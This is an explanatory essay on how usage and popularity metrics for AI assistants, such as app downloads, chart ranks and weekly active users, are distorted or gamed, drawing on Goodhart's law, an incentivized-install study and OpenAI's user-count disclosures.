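# Gaming of usage and popularity metrics used to judge AI assistants

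## What usage numbers are taken to show, and what counts as gaming them

AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Their developers, and the investors and journalists who follow those companies, commonly compare them by usage metrics. A usage metric is a count of recorded events (installs, sign-ins, messages) that someone offers as a sign that people use a product. A popularity signal is a public count or rank, such as a vote score or chart position, that other people can see and act on. Gaming a metric means acting to raise it without raising what it is meant to measure. Any gap between the number and what it is meant to measure is a distortion, and much distortion involves no gaming.

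Suppose two assistants each truthfully report 100 million monthly active users (MAU), meaning accounts or devices that were active at least once in the month. All users of the first open it every day, while users of the second each open it once a month. If the second assistant's visits fall evenly over 30 days, about 3.3 million people open it on a given day and about 23 million in a given week. The first has 100 million daily and weekly users, so it has thirty times as many daily users as the second even though their monthly figures are identical.

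Real products fall somewhere between the two imaginary assistants. DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, a compilation of statistics on internet use, uses data from the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb to put ChatGPT's monthly users at roughly 1.3 times its weekly users. The ratio would be 1 for the first imaginary assistant and about 4.3 for the second. A person who opens an assistant only on Mondays also produces a ratio of 1, so ChatGPT's low ratio doesn't establish daily use. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *AI metrics* (2025), calls weekly users "a pretty weak metric" because, he argues, something a person uses once a week isn't changing that person's life.

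### What each number counts

A download transfers an app from a store to a device. Apple counts a first-time download once per Apple Account, after the user taps "Get" or "Buy", and leaves out updates, redownloads and restored devices. The total-downloads figure in Apple's *Measuring app performance* includes redownloads, so a developer can truthfully quote two download numbers for one app. An install puts the app on a device. Google's definitions for the Play store separate install events from unique users. In Google's example, one user installs an app and another installs it, removes it and installs it again in the same week, which counts as three acquisition events and two users.

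Counts of daily, weekly and monthly active users (DAU, WAU and MAU) all require some activity in the period, but the threshold for "active" varies. Apple counts a device as active if it has at least one session, which can be as short as two seconds, according to the app-analytics company Appfigures. Apple's totals cover only users who agreed to share their data. Google counts a device as active if it has the app installed and has checked in with Google in the past 30 days, even if the owner has not opened the app.

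Retention is the share of a group of new users who are still active a given number of days later. Apple's *Performance metrics* gives the example of an app first downloaded on 100 devices on 1 May. If 20 of those devices have a session on 8 May, retention on that day is 20%.

A message is one request that a user sends to an assistant. A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that models read and write and that developers use for billing. Evans compares company charts of tokens generated to charts of internet bandwidth in 1996. Something is certainly growing, but more users, longer outputs, image and video generation, and automated agents all raise the token count, and more efficient models make it even harder to interpret.

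Stars and votes are popularity signals. A star is a bookmark that a user of the code-sharing site GitHub places on a project. According to GitHub's *saving repositories with stars*, many of the site's rankings depend on star counts. A vote records which of two models' answers a visitor to a public comparison site preferred.

People use these numbers for different purposes. Developers set goals by them. OpenAI wanted a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 and was only approaching that number in late July 2026, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*. Journalists then judge the company against the goal, as The Express Tribune did in the subheading of *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), which was about the miss. For investors, the number of paying firms may matter more than the number of people. Axios' *Anthropic faces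 AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time that April, based on data from the payments company Ramp. Advertisers care about the consumer audience, and MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* quoted an analyst at the market-research firm Emarketer who found Claude uncompetitive there. Researchers use company counts to make their own estimates, such as DataReportal's estimate that well over a billion people use standalone AI tools each month. Developers also offer activity as evidence of value. In August 2026 OpenAI said that users send about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, as the Chinese outlet TechWeb reported in *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026).

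### From a recorded event to a better model

People use recorded events, such as sign-ins, to judge which assistant has the better model. This assumes that each event represents an account, that the account represents a person, that the person chose to use the assistant, that the use benefited them, and that the benefit is evidence of a better model. Any one of these assumptions can be wrong even if the others are right.

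Usage logs can be inaccurate. For example, an app that resends a request after a dropped connection may log two messages when the user typed one.

The number of accounts or devices can differ from the number of people using them. DataReportal, citing Similarweb, reports that ChatGPT had 557 million monthly users of its mobile apps and 489 million unique visitors to its website in August 2025. Someone who used both is counted in both figures. Even if each figure were otherwise exact, the total number of people could be anywhere from 557 million to 1,046 million, depending on the overlap. Families who share a login cause the opposite error, because several people are counted as one.

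Usage counts can include real people who did not choose to use AI. More than 2 billion people a month see AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google places in its search results, but they came to search. DataReportal's total of a billion covers only standalone tools. Including AI Overviews would make it far larger without any change in anyone's behaviour.

Inferring benefit from use is the hardest step to check, because success and failure can produce the same usage data. Google's search engine aimed to send people away quickly, so a short visit was a good sign. For chatbots, Evans raises the case of a user who asks a question and doesn't try again. The answer may have been right, or wrong and believed, or so poor that the user gave up and went to Google.

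Finally, a benefit can come from something other than the model. The Emarketer analyst in MediaPost credited Claude with a solid base of business users but dismissed it as a consumer product. The same family of models could hardly earn both verdicts if audience size measured model quality. Much of an assistant's audience size depends on price, habit, brand and the apps already on people's phones.

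These steps can fail separately. If a firm requires its staff to use a particular assistant, an employee's recorded use is genuine, the account belongs to one person, and the assistant may well help. But the employee didn't choose the assistant, so their use isn't evidence that they prefer it to a rival.

### Five sources of distortion

Fabricated use consists of events from bots, scripts or invented records rather than real users. For example, a company fabricates ten thousand users if it runs that many scripted accounts to raise its daily count.

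In bought use, real people are paid, rewarded or subsidised to produce usage events, for example with a gift card for installing an app and sending one message.

In definitional inflation, a company widens who or what it counts but keeps the old label, so the number can grow even if usage doesn't. For example, it might switch from first-time downloads to total downloads, or from people who open an assistant to people who see its output somewhere.

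Honest counting errors come from the limits of measurement. A count can be too high because people who use several devices are counted more than once, or too low because, like Apple's, it includes only users who share their data.

The remaining source is a product change that raises the metric without helping the user. In the 1990s, websites boasted of "hits", which counted files sent from the server. A site that added buttons to its menu had more image files to send and so, as Evans recalls, got more hits. An assistant that splits one answer in two and waits for the user to type "continue" raises its message count in a similar way.

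Whether each of these counts as gaming depends on intent. Honest errors are never gaming, and fabricated use nearly always is. One exception is a scraper that opens fake accounts to harvest answers, which inflates the count only as a by-product. For the other three, it depends on why the company acted and what it then claims the number shows.

### Four hard cases

When a phone company gives its customers a free year of an assistant's paid tier, the customers who activate the offer are real, but the company has paid for them, so in a count of subscribers they are bought use. Their later messages are harder to classify. If a subsidy were enough to make those messages bought, most use of most assistants would be bought, since ordinary free tiers also subsidise messages and a Reuters article quoted by DataReportal put the paying share of ChatGPT's users below 2%. A workable test is which event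 the deal was meant to produce. The bundle was meant to produce sign-ups, so messages in the tenth month are decent evidence that people find the assistant worth opening at no charge. They don't show whether anyone would pay, but renewals at full price would. If the developer reported every eligible customer as a subscriber, including those who never activated the offer, it would be adding definitional inflation.

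The user does nothing to install a pre-installed assistant. Google began including pre-installs in its install statistics in 2019 (Android Developers Blog, 2019), while Apple counts a first-time download only when the user taps a button. An assistant that ships on a phone therefore adds to Google's count but would not add to Apple's. These installs are not fabricated, since the devices exist and the record is accurate, and nobody has paid the owners. A developer who calls them "adoption" is stretching the definition, but the store's statistics are not at fault.

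Software agents, which carry out multi-step tasks without a person prompting each step, can have their own accounts. If an employee runs ten agents that sign in daily, a count of active accounts may rise by ten. Reporting them as ten "people" would be definitional inflation, but the use isn't fabricated, because a real user runs the agents and may benefit a great deal from them. It would be fabricated if the assistant's developer had set up the accounts to raise its own total.

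The last case is a person who clears cookies, the small files a website uses to recognise a returning browser. Someone who clears them every week and never logs in can look like four or five visitors in a month. This overcount is an honest error, at least at first. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, OpenAI has acknowledged in its own study that multiple accounts, devices and cookies can cause duplicates. Once a company knows this, calling the total "people" without a caveat starts to look like a choice of definition rather than an error.

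### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Such distortions tend to grow once a number matters. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate their programmes, wrote in the 1970s that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". The second half of his law, which people quote less often, is that the indicator will also tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His example was police departments that officials judged by the share of crimes solved. Officers could raise the share by not recording a complaint until they had solved it, which made the figure misleading. They could also reward a burglar with a lighter sentence for confessing to other burglaries, some of which the burglar had probably not committed, which distorted the justice process itself.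 For AI assistants, fake accounts are an example of corrupting the indicator. A developer who reshapes the product around countable events, or trains the model for users' approval, is distorting the thing the indicator is meant to measure.

In the early 1970s central banks chose whichever measure of the money supply had tracked incomes most steadily and began to target it. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In a later first-person account, reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart describes this as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version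 in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her version is stronger than the original, which was about a statistical relationship and did not mean that every target is useless.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind the law. In their model, a regulator wants a goal *G* but can see only a metric *M*, and accepts whatever scores above some threshold. The regulator can be anyone who chooses by a metric, such as an investor or a product manager.

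In the *regressional* variant, the metric equals the goal plus random noise, $M = G + X$, so selecting for high *M* tends to select for both high *G* and high *X*. An investor who backs the most downloaded assistant of the month probably gets a good one that also had a lucky month, perhaps because a video about it spread. If quality and luck are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, an assistant three units above average on the metric has an expected quality one and a half units above average. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest variant to beat, since someone who knows how noisy the metric is can discount the score accordingly.

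*Extremal* failure occurs when selection pushes the metric into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Among people who spend between five and thirty minutes a day with an assistant, those who spend more time may well be getting more help. An account that is active eleven hours a day could belong to someone dependent on the assistant, or it could be run by a script. A developer who learned the pattern from ordinary users and then sought out the heaviest ones would be relying on it where nobody had tested it.

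The *causal* variant requires the regulator to intervene. Suppose a developer notices that satisfied users come back daily, and sends everyone a daily reminder. Daily returns go up but satisfaction doesn't, because the reminder increases returns directly, bypassing whatever had connected them to satisfaction. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher changing the grades.

Only the *adversarial* variant needs a second party with different aims. For example, a developer might pay a marketing agency for each new account, and the agency might find it cheaper to open accounts with scripts than to attract users with advertisements. Manheim and Garrabrant call such incentive failures cobra effects, after a story they treat as possibly legendary, in which people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

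Definitional inflation fits this scheme badly because the company replaces *M* with a larger measure and keeps the name. Nobody selects too hard on *M* or tampers with its causes.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising a metric is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between metric and goal. Long tails, where enormous gaps are rare but not negligible, favour the strong form. Usage counts plausibly have such tails. One person who clears cookies adds a handful of phantom visitors, while one operator with a script can add ten thousand accounts or ten million for much the same effort. The assistant at the top of a ranking is the most likely to have been inflated this way.

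## Downloads, installs and app-store rank

An app's download total still counts people who later stop using it. According to *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, people downloaded the ChatGPT app 1.9 billion times between October 2024 and September 2025. ChatGPT had nearly 800 million weekly users in August 2025, including people who only used the website. Part of the gap is people who tried the app and left, or who open it less than once a week. Part may also be people downloading the app again on a second phone, depending on how downloads were counted.

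### What the stores record

Apple's total downloads include redownloads but not updates or restored devices. In an average week of 2025, the store had 930 million downloads, 2.05 billion redownloads and 46.6 billion automatic updates, according to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. Across the whole store, adding redownloads roughly triples the download figure, and adding updates as well would multiply it by more than fifty.

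Some of Apple's figures count a second device and others don't. Someone who puts an assistant on a phone and later on a tablet, under one Apple Account, makes one first-time download and one redownload, as Apple's *App Store Downloads* defines them. Apple also gives developers a separate figure for installations, defined in its *Metric definitions*, which includes both devices and any installations by relatives through Family Sharing.

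Google counts devices as well as users and install events. In Google's *View app statistics*, a user acquisition is a user who installs an app while having it on no other device, and a device acquisition is a device that gains the app. The same behaviour can therefore add different amounts to each number:

| What happens | Apple first-time downloads | Apple total downloads | Google user acquisitions | Google device acquisitions | Google install events |
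|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First install on a phone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Automatic update | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deleted, then reinstalled months later | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Added to a second device, same account | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pre-installed on a newly activated phone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

According to Google's *Understand and grow your app's user base*, a watch or a PC can be the second device. Google counts a phone as a new device after its owner resets it. Google told developers in 2019 that returning users made up most of the growth of some apps. In mid-2026 Google changed the main figure in its store-page reports from completed acquisitions to unique clicks on the Install, Open or Pre-register buttons. The older metrics are still available elsewhere, but a developer who quotes the new one as "installs" would include people who already had the app.

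The download count on an app's Google Play page is a lifetime total, as Android Central's *Ask AC* explains, so it doesn't fall when people stop using the app. Apple shows no download count on its store pages, so for iPhone apps journalists rely on chart positions and on estimates by data firms.

### How the charts work

Neither Apple nor Google publishes its chart formula. Google tells developers only that popularity heavily influences its Top Charts, while relevance matters more in search. Apple's *Learn more about search results and ranking* lists downloads, ratings, reviews, launch date and matching text as factors, but it describes search, not the charts. Apple's promises to the British competition regulator, in *Commitments Concerning App Certainty and Developer Requests for Interoperability* (2026), also cover search but not the charts.

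People have learned how the charts work mostly by watching them move. Apple's rankings originally depended on the number of downloads and how quickly they came in, according to MacRumors' *Apple Implementing Changes to App Store Rankings to Promote Better App Discovery* (2013). In late July 2013 the marketing firm Fiksu saw apps with ratings of four stars or more climb without extra downloads, while poorly rated apps fell. MacRumors reported that the charts also began to refresh every three hours instead of every 15 minutes, which observers thought would reduce the effect of sudden bursts of downloads. *App store rank explained*, from the data firm Apptopia, dates the end of rankings based purely on downloads to about 2014. In the same article, Adam Blacker says he believes the stores use a moving average of four to seven days, though some developers whose apps have reached the top think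 the window is closer to 24 hours.

Ranking apps by only a few days of downloads favours short bursts. Suppose a chart uses average daily first-time downloads over the last four days. One assistant has 50 million daily users and gains 20,000 new ones a day. A second starts from nothing and gets 100,000 downloads a day for four days from a promotion. The second ranks higher because it has five times the downloads, though the first has 125 times as many users. The first can't keep its rank by pleasing its existing users, because they have already downloaded it. If the second's downloads stop when the promotion ends, its average falls by 25,000 a day and reaches zero after four days.

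In August 2025 a focus timer called Focus Friend displaced ChatGPT at the top of the American App Store. Its owner, the YouTube celebrity Hank Green, and his brother John had promoted it on their social channels. Appfigures' *The App That Dethroned ChatGPT Isn't What You'd Expect* (2025) estimates that it gained 1.4 million downloads in a week across both stores. Two weeks in it ranked 48th, and by early September it had left the combined chart, Appfigures found. None of this was improper. The chart accurately measured a week's curiosity, but a headline about an app "beating ChatGPT" would have been true but a poor guide to which one people used.

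Developers buy bursts of downloads because a high chart position attracts more. Go Fish Digital's *How Google Finds App Store Spam* quotes an account of how networks such as Tapjoy and Flurry sold developers enough downloads to reach the top of Apple's charts, where the visibility brought more. According to that account, good apps stayed there and bad ones dropped quickly. The article also covers a Google patent, filed in 2013, that proposes ranking apps by usage because faking usage costs far more than faking downloads. That defence is sensible only if people can't buy fake usage too, and sellers soon began offering it.

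### Which methods break the rules

Device farms are collections of phones that a few operators control, often with scripts, to install apps repeatedly. This fakes usage, and neither Apple's App Store nor Google Play allows developers to raise an app's rank this way.

Developers can pay a platform to list install offers inside "earn money" apps, where real people install the advertised app for a few cents or a gift card. According to *Understanding Incentivized Mobile App Installs on Google Play Store* (Farooqi, Feal and colleagues, 2020), Apple bans this, while Google discouraged it but tolerated it as long as it wasn't used to manipulate install counts or visibility. That condition is hard to make sense of, since every paid install raises the install count.

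The other methods are ordinary business practices. Both stores sell advertising. A phone company can exclude an assistant from its customers' data allowance or bundle a subscription with a contract, and a manufacturer can ship the app on the phone. Google lists pre-installs as a traffic source in its growth reports. All of these can make a count misleading without breaking a rule, and a company with a large existing audience can do it almost for free. Meta launched its Meta AI app in 2025 by renaming Meta View, an app that already had 2.5 million downloads, according to Appfigures' *This Week in Apps*. The new assistant inherited the old app's ratings and momentum. It gained an estimated 788,000 downloads in the next five days, but the earlier 2.5 million came from people who had installed Meta View.

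### An experiment with bought installs

Farooqi and colleagues tested the market for paid offers by publishing a simple voice-memo app on Google Play and ordering 500 installs from each of three platforms, asking users only to install the app and open it. They received 1,679 installs in total. Two of the platforms delivered all their installs within two hours. At the third, RankApp, 45% of the installs sent no data to the researchers' server, which suggests those users never opened the app.

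The app had one button, for recording a memo. On the two faster platforms 44% of users pressed it, compared with 6% on RankApp. A day later, seven people in the whole sample pressed it. Most of the users seem to have been semi-professional, since between 42% and 98% of them, depending on the platform, had at least one app on their phone with a word like "money" or "cash" in its name. There were also signs of automation, including a small device farm of 18 phones on one Wi-Fi network, all with their system restrictions removed. Google Play's public install count for the app still rose from zero to over 1,000.

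The researchers then monitored the market from March to June 2019. They automated eight money-earning apps to collect their offers, and found 2,126 offers for 922 apps. Just under half asked only for an install and paid the user $0.06 on average. The rest required some activity and paid $0.52 on average, with registering an account paying $0.34 and buying something inside the app paying $2.98. Developers could therefore buy registrations, time in the app and revenue, which a store might use as signals to filter out empty downloads. An ordinary advertised install cost about $1.22.

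To see whether the offers worked, Farooqi and colleagues compared the advertised apps with 300 others. Some platforms vetted developers, demanding tax documents and large deposits, and some did not:

| Outcome | Comparison apps | Apps on vetted platforms | Apps on unvetted platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public install count rose | 2% | 12% | 16% |
| Newly appeared in a top chart | 3.1% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
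| Developer later raised funding | 6.1% | 15.6% | 13.9% |

Apps promoted on unvetted platforms, which mostly sold installs alone, had higher install counts but were no more likely to reach the charts than the comparison apps. Vetted platforms mostly sold user activity, and their apps reached the charts more than twice as often as the comparison apps. This is consistent with Google using engagement as one factor in its chart rankings.

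As the researchers acknowledge, none of this shows that the offers caused the gains. A developer who buys installs is probably also buying ordinary advertisements and looking for investors. The funding result seems to me the weakest evidence of deception. The password manager Dashlane raised $110 million about two weeks after a week-long campaign, but a round of that size usually takes months to negotiate.

 

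Some developers may not have known about the offers. The researchers wrote to the makers of 136 popular apps, and all three who replied were unaware of them. One had hired marketing firms to find ordinary users. Such a firm can charge $1.22 for an install, buy one for $0.06 and keep the difference. Google's enforcement seemed light, as install counts later fell for only 2% of the apps on unvetted platforms and for none on the vetted ones.

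These prices and enforcement practices date from 2019, and both may have changed. Apple reported closing 40.4 million customer accounts and removing 90,608 apps for fraud in 2025, but it doesn't separate chart manipulation from other kinds of fraud. The later discussion of detection covers statistical methods for spotting such campaigns, including a 2019 study of download fraud.

### Assistant campaigns in 2025 and 2026

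Downloads of the Meta AI app jumped in spring 2026, and a post on X claimed that only 4.5% of new users were still using it after 30 days. That figure is hard to assess because retention varies with the country, the platform and what counts as a return. Later estimates suggest heavy losses but don't confirm the figure. In Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), Meta AI had 17.7% of daily users of chatbot apps in the US in August, just ahead of Gemini at 17.2%. Its churn, the rate at which users leave, had risen to 53.0%, and its users spent far less time in the app than rivals' users spent in theirs. An app can lose users quickly and still grow if enough new people keep arriving, and Meta can promote its app to everyone on Facebook and Instagram.

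By contrast, Claude kept most of its audience after a more conventional promotion. Anthropic ran a Super Bowl advertisement in February 2026, which Appfigures judged a success. Apptopia estimates that Claude's share of daily US chatbot-app users rose from 1.3% in December to 16.6% in July, though one advertisement can't account for all of that growth. By August, Claude's downloads were 57% below their March high, but its daily users were only 12.4% below their June peak. Someone tracking only downloads would have greatly overestimated the loss of users.

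In India, AI companies gave away paid plans through phone operators. In July 2025, Bharti Airtel began offering its roughly 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity's paid search assistant. At the end of October, its larger rival Reliance Jio began offering 18 free months of Google's paid Gemini plan. Epoch AI reports that Gemini's daily users in India grew 15% in November. The timing fits the Jio offer, but some of that growth would probably have happened anyway. ChatGPT's daily users in India grew sevenfold over about a year, and for most of that year OpenAI had no comparable giveaway there. Jio's first free subscriptions run out in spring 2027, so nobody knows yet how many customers will pay to renew.

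Chinese companies paid users more directly. Around the Spring Festival in February 2026, Tencent promised 1 billion yuan in cash gifts through its assistant Yuanbao, and Alibaba put 3 billion yuan into promoting Qwen. A user count from the holiday week mostly reflects the size of the gifts, although the people who collected them were real users and some will have asked the assistant a question. Counting how many of the same people still used the assistants a month or two later, after the payments had stopped, would be a fairer test.

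### What a place in the top ten might cost

The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that reaching first place on the American iPhone chart took 114,000 downloads a day in 2019 and about 156,000 around 2022, according to 9to5Mac. iDrop News' *Here's What It Takes for an App to Beat the Rest* describes a peak of 185,000 in 2020. If tenth place takes a third of the 2022 figure, or roughly 50,000 a day, and the chart averages downloads over four days, a new app with no other downloads would need about 200,000 installs in four days to reach it.

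At $1.22 each, the cost of an advertised install in the 2020 study, 200,000 installs would cost $244,000. Installs by American iPhone users may well cost several times more now, and at $5 each the total would be $1 million. If 4.5% of the new users remain after 30 days, the rate claimed for Meta AI in the post on X, the developer has 9,000 users and has paid about $27 for each at $1.22 per install. If 20% remain, it has 40,000 users and has paid about $6 for each.

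The chart position also brings in people who see the app there. Suppose that adds 100,000 free installs, of whom 20% stay, and that everyone who came for a paid offer leaves:

| Method | Price per install | Cost of 200,000 | Users left after 30 days | Cost per remaining user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid offer, install only | $0.06 | $12,000 | 20,000 | $0.60 |
| Paid offer with a task | $0.52 | $104,000 | 20,000 | $5.20 |
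| Ordinary advertising | $1.22 | $244,000 | 60,000 | $4.07 |

The offer prices are what users received, so developers paid somewhat more. On a chart that counts only downloads, the cheapest offers beat honest advertising by a wide margin, even though none of the paid users stay. If the chart also counts engagement, the developer has to pay users for tasks as well, and the advantage disappears. The lifetime install count is 300,000 in all three cases.

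## Active users: who is counted, how often, and doing what

A count of active users falls when people leave, unlike an install total, so it is a better guide to whether people still use an assistant. But the company has more choices in how to count them, because it must decide how long the period is, what stands for a person (an account, a cookie or a device) and what a person must do to qualify as active. Depending on these choices, the same server logs can produce very different but accurate totals.

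### Day, week and month

Take again two assistants with 100 million monthly users each, one that everybody opens daily and one that everybody opens once a month. Analysts usually express the difference as the DAU/MAU ratio: daily active users divided by monthly active users. Adding up the daily counts for a 30-day month gives the total number of days on which users were active, summed over all users. Dividing that total by 30 gives the average daily count, so

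$$\frac{\text{average DAU}}{\text{MAU}} = \frac{\text{average active days per monthly user}}{30}$$

A ratio of 20% therefore means that the average monthly user was active on six days. But an average of six days can come from very different groups of people:

| How 100 million monthly users behave | DAU | WAU | DAU/MAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone opens the assistant every day | 100m | 100m | 100% |
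| Everyone opens it once, on a random day | 3.3m | 23m | 3.3% |
| Everyone opens it on six random days | 20m | 83m | 20% |
| 17.2m open it every day, 82.8m open it once | 20m | 37m | 20% |

The two assistants with a 20% ratio have the same daily and monthly counts, but one has more than twice as many weekly users. All of that one's users use it occasionally, while the other depends on about a sixth of its users. Telling them apart requires the daily, weekly and monthly counts, and companies rarely publish all three.

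OpenAI publishes a weekly user count for ChatGPT. Mobile Dev Memo's *The WAU effect*, an article on an app-industry trade blog, calls this a curious choice, because the only other consumer product of that size known to report weekly users is Apple's App Store, with 813 million weekly visitors. The article offers several possible motives. Nobody can compare a weekly figure directly with the monthly figures of other large products. If many people drift in and out of ChatGPT, its monthly count would be much larger than its weekly one, and dividing revenue by the larger number would make each user look less valuable. A billion weekly users might also correspond to two billion monthly users, leaving much less room to grow.

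Announcing user numbers right after a launch also inflates a weekly count more than a monthly one. Suppose an assistant has 500 million weekly users and 800 million monthly users. It releases a new model, and 100 million people who would have come back later in the month come back that week instead. The weekly count rises by 20%, but the monthly count doesn't change.

The evidence for a huge hidden monthly audience is weak. At Similarweb's ratio of 1.3 monthly users to each weekly user, 1.2 billion weekly users would correspond to about 1.6 billion monthly ones. The ratio is even lower using Sensor Tower's estimate of about 1.1 billion monthly ChatGPT users in May 2026, when OpenAI's own weekly figure was between 900 million and 1 billion.

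There is also a decent technical argument for weekly counts, which is that they overstate the number of signed-out visitors by less than monthly counts do. A visitor who clears cookies is counted again as a new person, and these duplicates accumulate over longer periods.

### Accounts, cookies and devices

The server can't see who is typing. It sees a login, a cookie or a device identifier, and the company counts those. If $S$ people sign in with an average of $a$ accounts each, and $U$ people visit without signing in and leave an average of $c$ cookies each, then

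$$\text{reported users} = aS + cU$$

An assistant might have 1,000 users in a week, 800 of whom sign in. If a tenth of the 800 have two accounts, perhaps one for work and one for home, the company counts 880 accounts. If the other 200 leave an average of 1.5 cookies each, because some use both a phone and a laptop or clear their cookies during the week, the company counts them as 300 users. It then reports 1,180 users, which is 18% too many, even though nobody has done anything wrong.

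The overcount depends heavily on how many people stay signed out and how many cookies they leave. Keeping the assumption about double accounts, 1,000 people produce the following counts:

| Share of people who don't sign in | 1.5 cookies each | 3 cookies each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,120 | 1,195 |
| 20% | 1,180 | 1,480 |
| 40% | 1,260 | 1,860 |

The user count for an assistant that requires a login is therefore inflated only by double accounts, while the count for one that is open to anybody can be too high by a large fraction. Neither calculation includes people who use the assistant both signed in and signed out. If 100 of the 800 signed-in people also ask a question from a browser where they aren't signed in, the count rises by at least another 100. If 100 people share logins in pairs, the count falls by 50.

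A tenth of users could plausibly have a second account. Facebook estimated in its annual report for 2019 that duplicate accounts made up about 11% of its worldwide monthly users, and false accounts about another 5%. Facebook wanted each person to have one account and looked for violations. An assistant's developer has less reason to object to a second account, especially if the user pays for it.

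Overcounting distorts a growth rate only if the proportion of overcounting changes, because a constant proportion cancels out. Suppose 1,000 people all sign in, using 1,100 accounts between them, and the company then lets people use the assistant without an account. If 200 of them stop logging in and leave an average of 1.5 cookies each, the count rises from 1,100 to 1,180. The company can then report 7% growth even though it still has 1,000 users.

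### The ChatGPT footnote

ChatGPT has both signed-in and signed-out users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by researchers from OpenAI and universities, was published on 15 September 2025 and gave the first detailed account of the product's use. In a footnote, the researchers explain that they count signed-in users by distinct login credentials and signed-out users by browser cookies, and they acknowledge that the total can exceed the number of distinct people.

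The paper reports more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users at the end of July 2025, which its abstract presents as adoption by about 10% of the world's adults. There are roughly 5.8 billion adults, so 700 million would be closer to 12%. The lower figure leaves some room for duplicates and for the teenagers in the total, intentionally or not.

The paper also covers two different populations. According to UNU's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, the analysis of what people write to ChatGPT excludes signed-out users, anyone under 18, and business and education accounts. OpenAI's own summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, puts the sample of 1.5 million conversations next to the figure of 700 million weekly users. The findings describe only the adult, signed-in consumers among those 700 million, though a reader could easily take them to describe everyone.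 A signed-out visitor with one quick question may well behave differently.

OpenAI's later announcements differ in wording as well as in size:

| Date | Figure | What OpenAI counted |
|---|---|---|
| End of July 2025 | More than 700m weekly | ChatGPT, signed-in and signed-out |
| October 2025 | 800m weekly | ChatGPT |
| Late February 2026 | 900m weekly | ChatGPT |
| 31 July 2026 | More than 1bn "active users" | All OpenAI's products, no period given |
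| August 2026 | 1bn weekly | ChatGPT |
| Late September 2026 | 1.2bn weekly | "our collective" weekly users |

OpenAI's announcement of 31 July covered ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Work, which connects to outside applications, according to an AFP report on BNN Bloomberg. OpenAI wrote that its models "reach more than one billion active users", without saying whether it meant daily, weekly or monthly users. It later said that ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users only in August, so including the other products or counting over a longer period may have brought the milestone forward by a week or more.

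The September figure is similarly ambiguous. *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, describes the 1.2 billion as people who use ChatGPT weekly. *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, by The News in Data, quotes OpenAI's wording as "our collective 1.2B weekly users". If "collective" means all products together, the figure isn't directly comparable to earlier ones. OpenAI took more than five months to go from 900 million to 1 billion, then added 200 million in under two months. The faster growth could reflect a change in what is counted or ordinary causes such as students returning in September, and the public record isn't enough to separate the two.

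On Friday 4 December 2026, posts on social media drew attention to the footnote again, and Radar Digital reported on the dispute two days later. It found no proof of manipulation by OpenAI and no reliable public estimate of how many distinct people the 1.2 billion represents. It also couldn't establish when OpenAI began including signed-out visitors in its public totals, or whether the 2025 method still fully applies. OpenAI could settle most of this by publishing separate numbers for signed-in and signed-out users, which its researchers distinguished in 2025. On the same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's president had told staff to put a revenue measure ahead of user numbers.

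So the criticism OpenAI deserves is fairly narrow. It disclosed the method, but in a footnote to an academic paper, and then used the total in its pitch to advertisers. Advertisers care about duplicates more than most readers do. In the example of 1,000 people and 1,180 users, an advertiser that pays to show each user an advertisement three times will reach 15% fewer people than it thinks and show it to each of them about three and a half times. ChatGPT's advertisers can't reach every user in OpenAI's total anyway, because advertisements appear only on the Free and Go plans.

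If the 18% overcount from the example applied to ChatGPT, 1.2 billion users would be about 1.02 billion people. If the rate of double accounts were the same but 40% of people were signed out with three cookies each, they would be about 645 million people. Both figures are illustrations, since nobody outside the company knows the inputs.

### Opening, prompting or seeing an answer

The choice of which action counts as use can change a user count as much as duplicates can. Meta launched Muse, a software agent, in September 2026. A few weeks later, The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported from Meta's internal data that more than 4 million people used Muse "in some way" each week, and more than 3 million of them gave it at least one prompt. Roughly a quarter of weekly users therefore sent no prompt. They may have opened the app and left, or read a report on a job they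 had set up earlier, which for an agent is real use. Meta could truthfully have announced either number, and the larger is about a third higher.

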